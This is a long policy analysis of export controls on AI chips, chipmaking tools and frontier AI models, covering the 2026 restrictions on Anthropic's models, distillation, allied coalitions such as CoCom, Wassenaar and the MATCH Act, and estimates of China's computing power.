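In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon test. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted the order lifted, but if the results are right, foreign users could have got the help described in this particular finding from other models. Officials may have been more worried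 about the capabilities that a better method of bypassing the safeguards would unlock.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June Commerce allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations without a licence. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained an additional filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

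The letter left open whether using a model over the internet is legally an export. Commerce treated it as one, contrary to BIS's earlier opinions on remote access. The main regulation it cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, not every foreigner. Harvard Law Review suggests that the government could defend the order by arguing that users can extract a model's abilities through its answers, so giving them access amounts to handing over the technology. But people can also reverse-engineer ordinary programs, and the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude programs in the form that computers run.

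No court settled the matter. An American legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The control list has had no entry specifically for model weights since 4E091 was removed. Commerce could still send another company a similar letter, and that company could challenge it on the same grounds.

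### Who else can supply a strong model

The number of capable suppliers depends on what the buyer wants the model to do. For general use, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) places five Chinese model families at or near the frontier: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and MiniMax. With OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that makes at least eight suppliers.

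American companies use the Chinese models too. The chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, The Record reported in November 2026 in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to the model of their choice. Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers can change models easily and probably care more about price than most, so this figure is a poor guide to the whole market.

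A buyer who wants a model that can break into computers has fewer suppliers to choose from. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 that government institutes in Britain and the United States ran in July 2026. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The most serious result was the ability to run arbitrary code, which the best closed models achieved for about 20 of the 41 flaws on average and Kimi K3 never achieved. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results from them.

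In mid-2026, all the suppliers capable of the most dangerous of these tasks were American. But an open-weight model could already succeed occasionally in attacking a weakly defended network.

Chip controls can slow Chinese developers' next models but cannot recall those already published. If Kimi K3's weights take up one byte per parameter, the file is 2.8 terabytes. It fits on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in under 40 minutes.

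### Distillation

A company can also acquire some of a closed model's abilities without having its weights. In distillation, developers send many prompts to a stronger model, collect the answers, and train their own model to give similar ones. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $40,000 at an assumed price of $20 per million tokens. If the company spread the work over 1,000 accounts, each would send only 1,000 prompts, which could easily pass for normal use.

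Distillation copies only some of a model's abilities, because the new model is trained on the answers that the company's prompts draw out. The company also needs a good model to start from and chips to train it on. Distillation is therefore more useful for catching up with a leader than for overtaking one.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). The technique is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

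Nobody has established how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the companies had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts come from parties with an interest in the answer, and outsiders cannot see what data the companies used.

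A control on weights does not prevent distillation, because the customer uses the model's answers and never receives the weights. To prevent it, a developer has to identify its customers and look for suspicious patterns across their accounts. In August 2026 Tech Policy Press reported that some US officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation. Restrictions would not take back the answers that Chinese companies had already collected, and American users would lose a cheap supplier.

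### Whether to control weights

One argument for controlling model weights, which BIS made in 2025, is that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights could keep using the model indefinitely and could remove its safeguards more easily than someone with only remote access. The risk of theft grows with the number of data centres that store the weights. If each data centre has a 2% chance of losing the weights to theft in any year, independently of the others, a developer that uses 20 data centres has a 70% chance of at least one theft within three years. With five data centres, the chance is 26%.

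A control like the one in the 2025 rule would also place little burden on developers, who already guard their weights closely, or on foreign customers, who could keep using the models remotely. It would be useful even if its effect were temporary. If open-weight developers need eight months to match a dangerous new ability, a successful control gives defenders those eight months to repair their systems.

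The case against controlling AI models is that the protection is brief and hard to target. The number of operations used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Once a foreign developer has published a comparable model, the controls burden only the companies that obey them. Just Security adds that controls on open models would do little about domestic misuse and would require developers to check who their users are, which would defeat the purpose of publishing the models openly.

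Restrictions on access cause further problems. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning, and argue that such models are becoming part of national cyber defence. They suggest that dependent countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American labs were born abroad, so a ban on foreign nationals can shut out many of the engineers who build the models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June letter, and they describe the release as a response to it. Z.ai had almost certainly built the model before the letter, but it could use the letter to advertise a product that Washington couldn't switch off.

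These objections are much stronger against the 2026 letter than against the 2025 rule. The rule exempted any model that was no better than what people could already download. For the letter, Anthropic published the comparison with other models, after the order had taken effect. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead identify the technical features that worry it and publish a temporary control-list entry, so every developer would know in advance which models need a licence.

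## Getting the supplier countries to act together

The Commerce Department could cut foreign users off from Anthropic's models with a letter because Anthropic is an American company, but most chip hardware comes from several countries. If the United States refuses a sale that another supplier country allows, China gets the goods and the American supplier loses the business.

### The smallest coalition for each layer

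Earlier counts of suppliers show which governments have to take part. For each item, this is the shortest list of governments that could together deny it to China:

- **EUV lithography:** the Netherlands. Germany and the United States could also stop production by withholding parts.
- **Immersion DUV lithography:** the Netherlands and Japan.
- **Etching, deposition and inspection tools:** the United States and Japan, with the Netherlands and South Korea for some machines.
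- **EUV photoresist:** Japan.
- **High-bandwidth memory (HBM):** South Korea and the United States.
- **Leading-edge foundry services:** Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

Controlling any one item takes at most four governments. Leaving one out can make the controls fail, since the two South Korean companies have 83% of the HBM market. Adding a country with no suppliers brings no more supply under control, though it may help to catch smugglers.

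### Why the members disagree

American officials regard Chinese AI as a military danger and accept some lost sales to slow it down. Taiwan faces the most direct threat, because Beijing claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. Japan has a territorial dispute with China. South Korea's armed forces mainly prepare for a war with North Korea, and the Netherlands has no territorial dispute with Beijing.

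The sales at risk differ too. Tokyo Electron relied on China even more than ASML did in 2024, and China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen to about a fifth, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). That is still a lot for the largest company in the Netherlands to give up. Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 the bank JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% because it expected new American restrictions.

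South Korean companies lose little by withholding HBM from China while it is scarce, because other customers will buy it. But Samsung and SK hynix also produce much of their ordinary memory at factories in China. Those factories need American tools to stay competitive and Chinese permission to operate, so the United States and China can both put pressure on South Korea.

### The incentive to sell when others refuse

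Suppose two countries, A and B, make the same tool, and sales to one buyer earn a total profit of 10 a year. If both countries sell, they make 5 each. If only one refuses, the other takes all the business and makes 10. If both refuse, neither makes a profit, but the buyer goes without the tool, which gives each country a security benefit worth 7.

| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
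| **A sells** | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

A does better by selling, whether or not B sells. It gets 10 instead of 7 if B refuses, and 5 instead of 0 if B sells. The same is true for B, so both sell and get 5 each, although each would get 7 if both refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

After October 2022, American toolmakers had to cut back sales to some Chinese companies, while their foreign competitors Tokyo Electron and ASML went on supplying them.

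Different numbers change the result:

- **A greater sense of threat.** If the security benefit is 12, neither country gains by selling while the other refuses. But each will still sell if it expects the other to, so they need a way to reassure each other.
- **Retaliation.** If the buyer's government can impose a cost of 3 on each country that refuses, joint refusal is worth only 4. Both countries then prefer to go on selling, and there is no agreement worth enforcing.
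- **Penalties.** If a third country fines every seller 4, selling alone brings in 6, which is less than 7. Selling still pays slightly if the other country sells. A fine of 6 makes refusal the better choice in every case.
- **Repeated sales.** A country that breaks an agreement gains 3 in the first year. If the other country then starts selling too, the cheat loses 2 in every later year and is worse off overall after two of them. If it can hide its sales for four years, it gains 12, and the other country would have to sell for more than six years to wipe out that gain.

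A coalition therefore depends heavily on its members' ability to notice cheating. EUV lithography is the exception because no other company can take ASML's place. When the Dutch government refuses to allow an export, ASML loses the sale, but no rival gains it.

### CoCom and the Toshiba-Kongsberg breach

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It began work in Paris around 1950 and eventually had 17 members: all the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and China. Any member could veto another's request for an exception to sell a listed item.

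CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the lists under its own law. Its members had a common enemy, but they also came under American pressure. In the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc.

The best-known breach took place in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four machines for milling ship propellers for about $17 million. Kongsberg, an arms company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls. CoCom restricted machines of this kind, so Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that it was exporting a simpler model. Nobody asked CoCom for an exception, so its members had no chance to veto the sale.

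The deal stayed secret until an employee of the trading company that had arranged it wrote to CoCom at the end of 1985. Japanese officials at first accepted the companies' denials, and the case became public only in 1987. US officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines. How much they helped is uncertain, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

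In 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from the American market for three years, and barred the parent company, Toshiba, from US government contracts for the same period. Japan raised its own penalties for illegal exports. The $17 million sale cost the companies far more than they earned from it, but only because an insider reported it and the American market was too large for them to give up.

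### Wassenaar's limits

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996, with Russia as a member. Its members agree on common lists, but each decides for itself whether to license an export, and none can veto another's sales as they could under CoCom.

The lists are slow to change because every change needs consensus, which lets Russia block any proposal. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, members usually have one chance a year to add an item, and an addition can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. The founding document states that the arrangement will not be "directed against any state or group of states", so members could not use it to control exports to China alone even if Russia left.

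The lists still matter because most allied countries built their export laws around them and similar agreements. When the United States restricted chips and tools not on the lists, its allies had to find separate legal grounds to do the same.

### The 2023 agreement and the national lists

In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly agreed to restrict exports of chipmaking tools together, but they published no joint text. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their plans in March. Japan's controls, on 23 types of tool, took effect in July, and the Dutch controls followed in September.

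Chinese companies used the interval to buy chipmaking tools. A Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS found that China imported $5 billion of them in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan.

The agreement also left gaps. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, described three of them to a Senate committee in February 2023:

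- Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help Chinese factories make advanced chips, while Americans needed a licence.
- The allies did not restrict sales to particular companies, as the US Entity List does.
- They had no specific controls on goods that help China to make its own chipmaking tools.

Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan had not adopted a presumption of denial either. A Japanese company therefore had a reasonable hope of getting a licence, while an American competitor could expect a refusal.

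Even so, three governments had agreed within months on controls that Wassenaar could not have adopted. Others then wrote nearly identical national controls on items that Russia's membership had kept off Wassenaar's common lists, an approach that officials call "Wassenaar minus one". In 2024 Britain, France, Canada, Japan and several other countries published such controls on quantum computers and on technology for the newest type of transistor, among other things.

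The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted matching controls in September 2024. It also waived its licence requirement for exports of these items to countries with equivalent rules, so a country that joined gained easier access to American technology.

The European Union went further in 2025 by adding many of the same items, including some chipmaking tools and advanced chips, to its common list of dual-use goods. The update took effect in November. The list applies in all 27 member states, so a company can't avoid it by exporting from another member state. But national officials still decide on each licence application, and officials in different countries may judge the same Chinese buyer differently.

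The method suits lists of items, which governments can copy from one another. It is less effective for controls on particular companies or on servicing, because several of the governments lack the legal powers that the United States uses.

### What the allies' laws allow

The table below follows the comparison by CSIS, which dates from early 2025. WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction.

| Power | United States | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
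|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control items that are not on multilateral lists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict named buyers | Yes | Only through sanctions | WMD and some military buyers | Yes, but narrower than the US power | Yes, but narrower than the US power |
| Restrict unlisted goods according to their use | Yes, including for advanced chipmaking | WMD and military uses, possibly others | WMD and military uses | WMD and military uses | WMD and military uses |
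| Restrict services by citizens and companies | Yes, including for advanced chipmaking | WMD only | WMD only | WMD only, but another law protects industrial technology | WMD only, but other rules limit help to Chinese chipmakers |
| Control foreign-made goods that use its technology | Yes | No | No | No | No |

All four allies could therefore ban a type of machine if they wanted to. The Netherlands did so under an article of EU law that allows national controls for public security. Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law.

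Companies can get round a list of controlled machines more easily if a country lacks the other powers. In 2019, during a dispute with South Korea, Japan began to require individual licences for exports there of several chemicals used in electronics. A World Bank analysis found that Japanese companies moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal because Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Japan's photoresist makers have plants in South Korea and Taiwan, and could move production there if Japan restricted sales of photoresist to China.

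U.S. allies' export controls now have a gap that U.S. controls once had. For years, the United States blocked sales of advanced chips to the Chinese military but allowed sales to other Chinese buyers, and shell companies bought the chips for the military.

Some of the gaps have narrowed. In early 2025 no ally was known to have put end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip companies. That June, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies now need their government's permission to supply them.

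CSIS concludes that weak laws explain only part of the difference between the allies and the United States, because governments also need enforcement staff and the will to act. The Dutch and Japanese controls support this, since both governments used existing laws but acted only after months of negotiation.

### Pressure as an alternative

The United States can also try to control allied exports itself. In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to some foreign tools that contain any American-origin chip, and it counted chips made with American machines as American-origin. CSIS points out that this definition covers effectively every chip in the world, so almost any modern machine contains one.

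Japan and the Netherlands are exempt from this rule, though it remains a threat that Washington has not carried out against them. South Korea is not exempt, so American rules cover some tools and all HBM sold from there. Seoul might gain an exemption if it adopts equivalent controls.

An earlier American attempt to control European exports failed. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to delay a Soviet gas pipeline by forbidding American companies' European subsidiaries, and European companies with American licences, to supply equipment for it. The British and French governments ordered companies to honour their contracts, and the administration lifted the ban after about five months. The United States has more leverage over ASML, because ASML's light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego.

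Members of Congress want to use that leverage. The MATCH Act, which they introduced in both houses on 2 April 2026, would give allies a deadline to adopt controls as strict as the American ones. If an ally missed the deadline, US agencies would have to apply American controls to its toolmakers, either by claiming authority over the machines directly or by restricting what the toolmakers may do with American components.

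The sponsors have already changed the bill. The table compares the original, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), with the version its lead sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Baumgartner, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

| | April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
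| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Review of applications to export tools | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered Chinese plants | Denial | Licence required |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

The April version covers every immersion DUV machine, regardless of accuracy, and several types of etching and deposition tool. It would therefore stop buyers from getting machines that fall just below a limit. The bill also covers all the factories of five Chinese chipmakers: CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Rep. Baumgartner).

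A longer deadline gives allies more time to pass their own rules, but it also gives Chinese companies more time to buy. At their 2024 rate of about 90 immersion machines a year, they could take delivery of 37 in 150 days, 59 in 240 days, and 74 with the full extension in the June version. Even 37 is several times as many as Huawei's 2026 target requires. Both versions require US officials to take steps against stockpiling before they grant an extension, but only ASML and the Dutch government can hold back a Dutch machine during that time.

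Two provisions make the bill easier for allies to accept. The first exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, which protects Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC. The second allows the US to lift its controls for any country that adopts matching ones. If that country later weakened its own controls, US officials would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days.

A law would also bind the United States. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that no future president could drop these controls alone. The guarantee would last only five years, but allies have reason to want it, because Washington lifted its restrictions on chip-design software after five weeks in return for rare earths. A government that gives up sales needs to know that the United States won't soon make a separate deal with Beijing.

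### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond US borders. In November 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson said that each country should set its own export rules and called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the Netherlands could not accept the law. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

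IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Dutch critics also complain that American companies receive unfair exemptions, such as Nvidia's permission to sell advanced chips to China. According to the article, up to $9 billion of ASML's Chinese sales is at risk, far more than the usually cited $1–1.5 billion of servicing revenue.

John Moolenaar, a sponsor of the bill who chairs the House committee on China, had given the sponsors' answer in October. He told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that the United States and the Netherlands share a security interest, and that China will use ASML's machines to build an industry that eventually drives ASML out of the market. The bill's text also refers to a "level global playing field", since American toolmakers already face restrictions that their foreign rivals do not.

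Moolenaar's argument is about whether ASML should sell, while the Dutch government's is about who should decide. The Netherlands has already blocked EUV machines and restricted several immersion models, so it may be willing to go further on its own. A deadline set in Washington makes that harder, because any new Dutch rule will look like obedience to the United States. But the Dutch have been slow without a deadline, and as a result Chinese factories have more than 300 immersion machines.

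If China will replace ASML's machines anyway, as Moolenaar predicts, ASML gives up less by leaving the market early, but the control is also less useful because China would soon have its own machines.

In early December the bill was close to passing. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Support had grown after a controversy over Nvidia and possible chip smuggling. Senator Ruben Gallego thought the MATCH Act was too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027.

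The defence bill's text, published on 8 December, nevertheless included the MATCH Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the House could vote that week. They quote Chris McGuire, who judged the act softer than the original but said it would still block several advanced tools that companies may now sell to China. ASML publicly opposed the act, warning of effects throughout the chip industry (Boero, 2026, *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions*). On 9 December Sjoerdsma, who was in Washington to lobby against the act, put its chance of passing at more than 90% (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Sjoerdsma*).

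### What Pax Silica commits its members to

The United States has also tried a looser form of cooperation. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that coordinate their supply chains for chips and AI, from raw materials to finished hardware. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia have signed its declaration. The Netherlands joined in June 2026, and the European Commission, Germany and Greece have joined too.

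Members of Pax Silica promise to work together on secure supplies, research and common standards, and can discuss export controls. The declaration is not binding, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). It does not oblige members to refuse sales, adopt controls or contribute money. The United States has set up a $250 million fund for infrastructure and critical minerals.

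The Dutch government hoped that joining would persuade Congress that new restrictions on ASML were unnecessary. So far it has not. A week before the Netherlands joined, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML that the US government feared one of the company's most advanced machines had reached China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China.

Pax Silica's membership also fits a focus on supply security better than one on export controls. In June, Argentina, Chile, Kazakhstan and other countries were preparing to join. Several of them have minerals that chip companies need, but none makes lithography machines. Still, if the group gives its members other sources of materials that now come mainly from China, they will have less to fear from Chinese retaliation, and controls on tools will be easier to agree on.

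### China's countermeasures

China has tried to deter supplier countries from cooperating. When the Netherlands began to align with American policy, China's ambassador there warned that his country "won't just swallow this". In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its rules on immersion machines, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium. Manufacturers use these metals in specialised chips, infrared equipment and optical fibre. China produces about 98% of the world's newly refined gallium and more than half of its germanium.

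On 3 December 2024, China banned exports of both metals to the United States, a day after Washington announced its controls on HBM and more chipmaking tools. The ban did not apply to the Netherlands or Japan. Selective retaliation of this kind gives other countries a reason not to align with the United States.

Rare earths gave Beijing more leverage because carmakers and arms companies also need them. China began to require licences for seven of these metals in April 2025, and in October it announced a much wider system. Like the American foreign direct product rule, this system would have covered some foreign products, including some with as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value. After Presidents Trump and Xi met later that month, Beijing suspended the October rules for a year, along with its ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States. In return, Washington suspended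 part of its own controls, the rule on affiliates of Entity List companies.

In 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. The Chinese government then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia packages in China, and European carmakers warned that production lines would stop. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

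China can also pressure companies directly. IO+ reports that in 2026 China adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If the MATCH Act passes, ASML could break American rules by servicing a machine in China and Chinese rules by refusing to. When supporters moved to add the bill to the defence package in July, Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

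In the payoff example, such measures lower the value of joint refusal. They work best against a country that faces them alone. Allies could share stockpiles, compensate affected companies or agree to retaliate together, but no agreement requires them to.

China's power is also temporary. Refineries obtain gallium as a by-product of making alumina from bauxite, and other countries could build such plants within a few years if buyers guaranteed a price. After rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped during a territorial dispute in 2010, Japan helped finance an Australian producer and reduced its dependence on China. Each time China threatens to cut off supplies, it gives other countries a reason to do the same, just as American controls encourage Chinese factories to buy Chinese tools.

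### Which coalitions are feasible

The feasibility of joint controls depends on whether each country whose participation is necessary would rather have all of them refuse to sell than have all of them sell. If so, the countries need assurance that the others will also refuse, and a way to detect cheating. A country that would rather keep selling also needs compensation or outside pressure. The table applies this to each layer.

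| Layer | Who must join | Who could defeat the control | What they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands | Netherlands | Little: the control has been in place since 2019 |
| Immersion DUV machines | Netherlands, Japan | Either one | For the Dutch, control over their own decision and help against retaliation; for Japan, proof that ASML will not take Nikon's sales |
| Servicing and spare parts | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Netherlands above all | New powers over services, and a list of plants |
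| Etching and deposition tools | United States, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea | Japan; increasingly, Chinese toolmakers | The same restricted buyers in every country |
| EUV photoresist | Japan | Japan | Secure supplies of Chinese materials, and cooperation from Taiwan and South Korea over plants there |
| HBM | South Korea, United States | South Korea | Protection for Korean factories in China |
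| Foundry services | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Taiwan or South Korea | Quick licences for ordinary chips, and help in identifying customers |
| Finished AI chips | United States, Taiwan, and countries with resellers or data centres | Any country that tolerates resale | Reliable access to chips, and support for customs and inspections |
| Closed AI models | United States, for the strongest | Any developer that catches up | Agreement on which abilities are dangerous |
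| Open-weight AI models | China, among others | Anyone with a copy | No coalition of supplier countries can do it |

After EUV, the supplier countries are closest to a working coalition on HBM and foundry services. Few governments have to agree, the foreign direct product rule already covers the sales, and the companies have plenty of other customers. That would change if demand for AI chips fell and the companies needed Chinese orders to fill idle factories.

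Etching and deposition tools are harder to control jointly, because the coalition needs up to four governments and Chinese companies already make many of the simpler machines. A joint control would work better on the few types they can't yet make, such as the most advanced tools for atomic layer deposition, than on the whole category.

One more agreement could make the most difference in immersion lithography, because only the Netherlands and Japan have to act and Chinese output is still tiny. Japan has a second source of influence because it sells parts that China's own immersion machines need, although the Dutch decision gets most of the attention. If the Netherlands stopped selling machines but Japan kept selling those parts, China would lose ASML as a supplier but could still buy the parts it needs to build its own machines.

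## Judging whether the controls have worked

Governments that Washington asks to join the controls will want to know what the existing ones have achieved. An analyst can find out in four steps:

1. State the aim.
2. Estimate how much computing power the target has.
3. Estimate how much it would have had without the controls.
4. Look for effects on the target's AI work, and for costs at home.

Judging the controls requires settling their aim first, because the same facts can mean success for one aim and failure for another. If China's computing power doubles while America's quadruples, the American lead grows, but China's army has more computing power to draw on than before. The judgment also depends on when it is made. CSIS quotes Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who introduced the broad controls, as expecting to have achieved much of the aim in "five or six years", which would be about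 2028.

### How much computing power China has

Chinese AI companies don't publish how many chips they can use, so ChinaTalk made an estimate in 2026 by adding up four sources.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Controls that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Limits on finished chips, and H200 licences |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | The same limits, with inspections and location checks |
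| Sold by Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Controls on tools, foundry services and HBM |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres |
| All | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The total is about a seventh of the 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers had supplied worldwide. ChinaTalk's overall range runs roughly from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones, but the four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the 90% range is narrower, at roughly 2.2–4 million.

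The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD publish their accounts. More than four-fifths of the computing power bought legally came from the A800, H800 and H20, Nvidia's modified chips for China. The roughly 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, because the unit doesn't account for their fast memory.

Huawei accounts for 78% of the Chinese-designed total, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. If a 910B has one die and a 910C has two, Huawei needed 1.9 million dies. TSMC made more than 2.9 million for Huawei's front companies, so Huawei could have built all of these chips with Taiwanese dies. Most of the memory was also foreign. The 904,000 is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese factories can make on their own.

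Rented computing is the least certain source. ChinaTalk estimated it with a Monte Carlo simulation, a program that repeatedly picks random values for each uncertain quantity and records the spread of the results. The biggest variable is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses through the American company Oracle. ChinaTalk also had to guess how many deals remain undiscovered, because none of the four major American cloud providers would disclose how much of their computing power serves Chinese companies.

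ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to reach the chips. That seems wrong for a run that stays inside one data centre, since the developers only have to send their data there and collect the finished model.

### Checking the total

A second ChinaTalk writer estimated how much computing power China's AI industry needs, without seeing the first result. The calculation has four steps:

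1. Answering requests, from chatbots to video recommendations and surveillance, keeps about 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock.
2. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so this work needs 431,000.
3. Training takes 298 million chip-hours a year. If a training chip does 2,336 useful hours a year, that needs another 128,000.
4. Together these come to about 558,000. If only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment, the country has 2.8 million.

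The match with the first estimate is less impressive than it looks, because the last step divides 558,000 by an assumed 20%. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives a total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. The method also seems to count idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes idle chips. Averaged over the year, about 271,000 are running, and dividing that number by 20% gives only 1.4 million.

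According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's total, excluding rented chips, is 1.8 million out of 20 million, or 9%. The two results are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took several of its sales figures from Epoch AI.

These shares are already out of date. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. Nvidia alone is due to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the earlier world total. To keep a seventh of the combined stock, Chinese companies would have to add 3.3 million that year, almost four times Huawei's expected output.

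### How the smuggling estimates compare

Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun after the United States tightened its chip limits in October 2023. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites interviews by The Information in mid-2024 with members of eight smuggling networks. Each network showed evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

CNAS (2025) looked for smuggled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Server listings offered about 1,200 chips on average and listings for separate cards offered about 400, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. It used the number of sellers and how much each one sold to estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from under 20,000 to almost 800,000.

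Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts with allegations of diverted or missing chips in indictments and news reports, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling gives a middle estimate of 530,000. The second, adapted from the CNAS method, estimates sales on the Chinese grey market and gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

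Estimates of total smuggling depend heavily on the assumed detection rate. Suppose 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. If journalists and prosecutors have found a quarter of all smuggling, which is Epoch AI's middle assumption, the true total is 520,000. If they have found 80%, it is about 160,000, and if they have found 10%, it is 1.3 million. Almost nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, neither of which has been proven in court.

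| H100-equivalents smuggled | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

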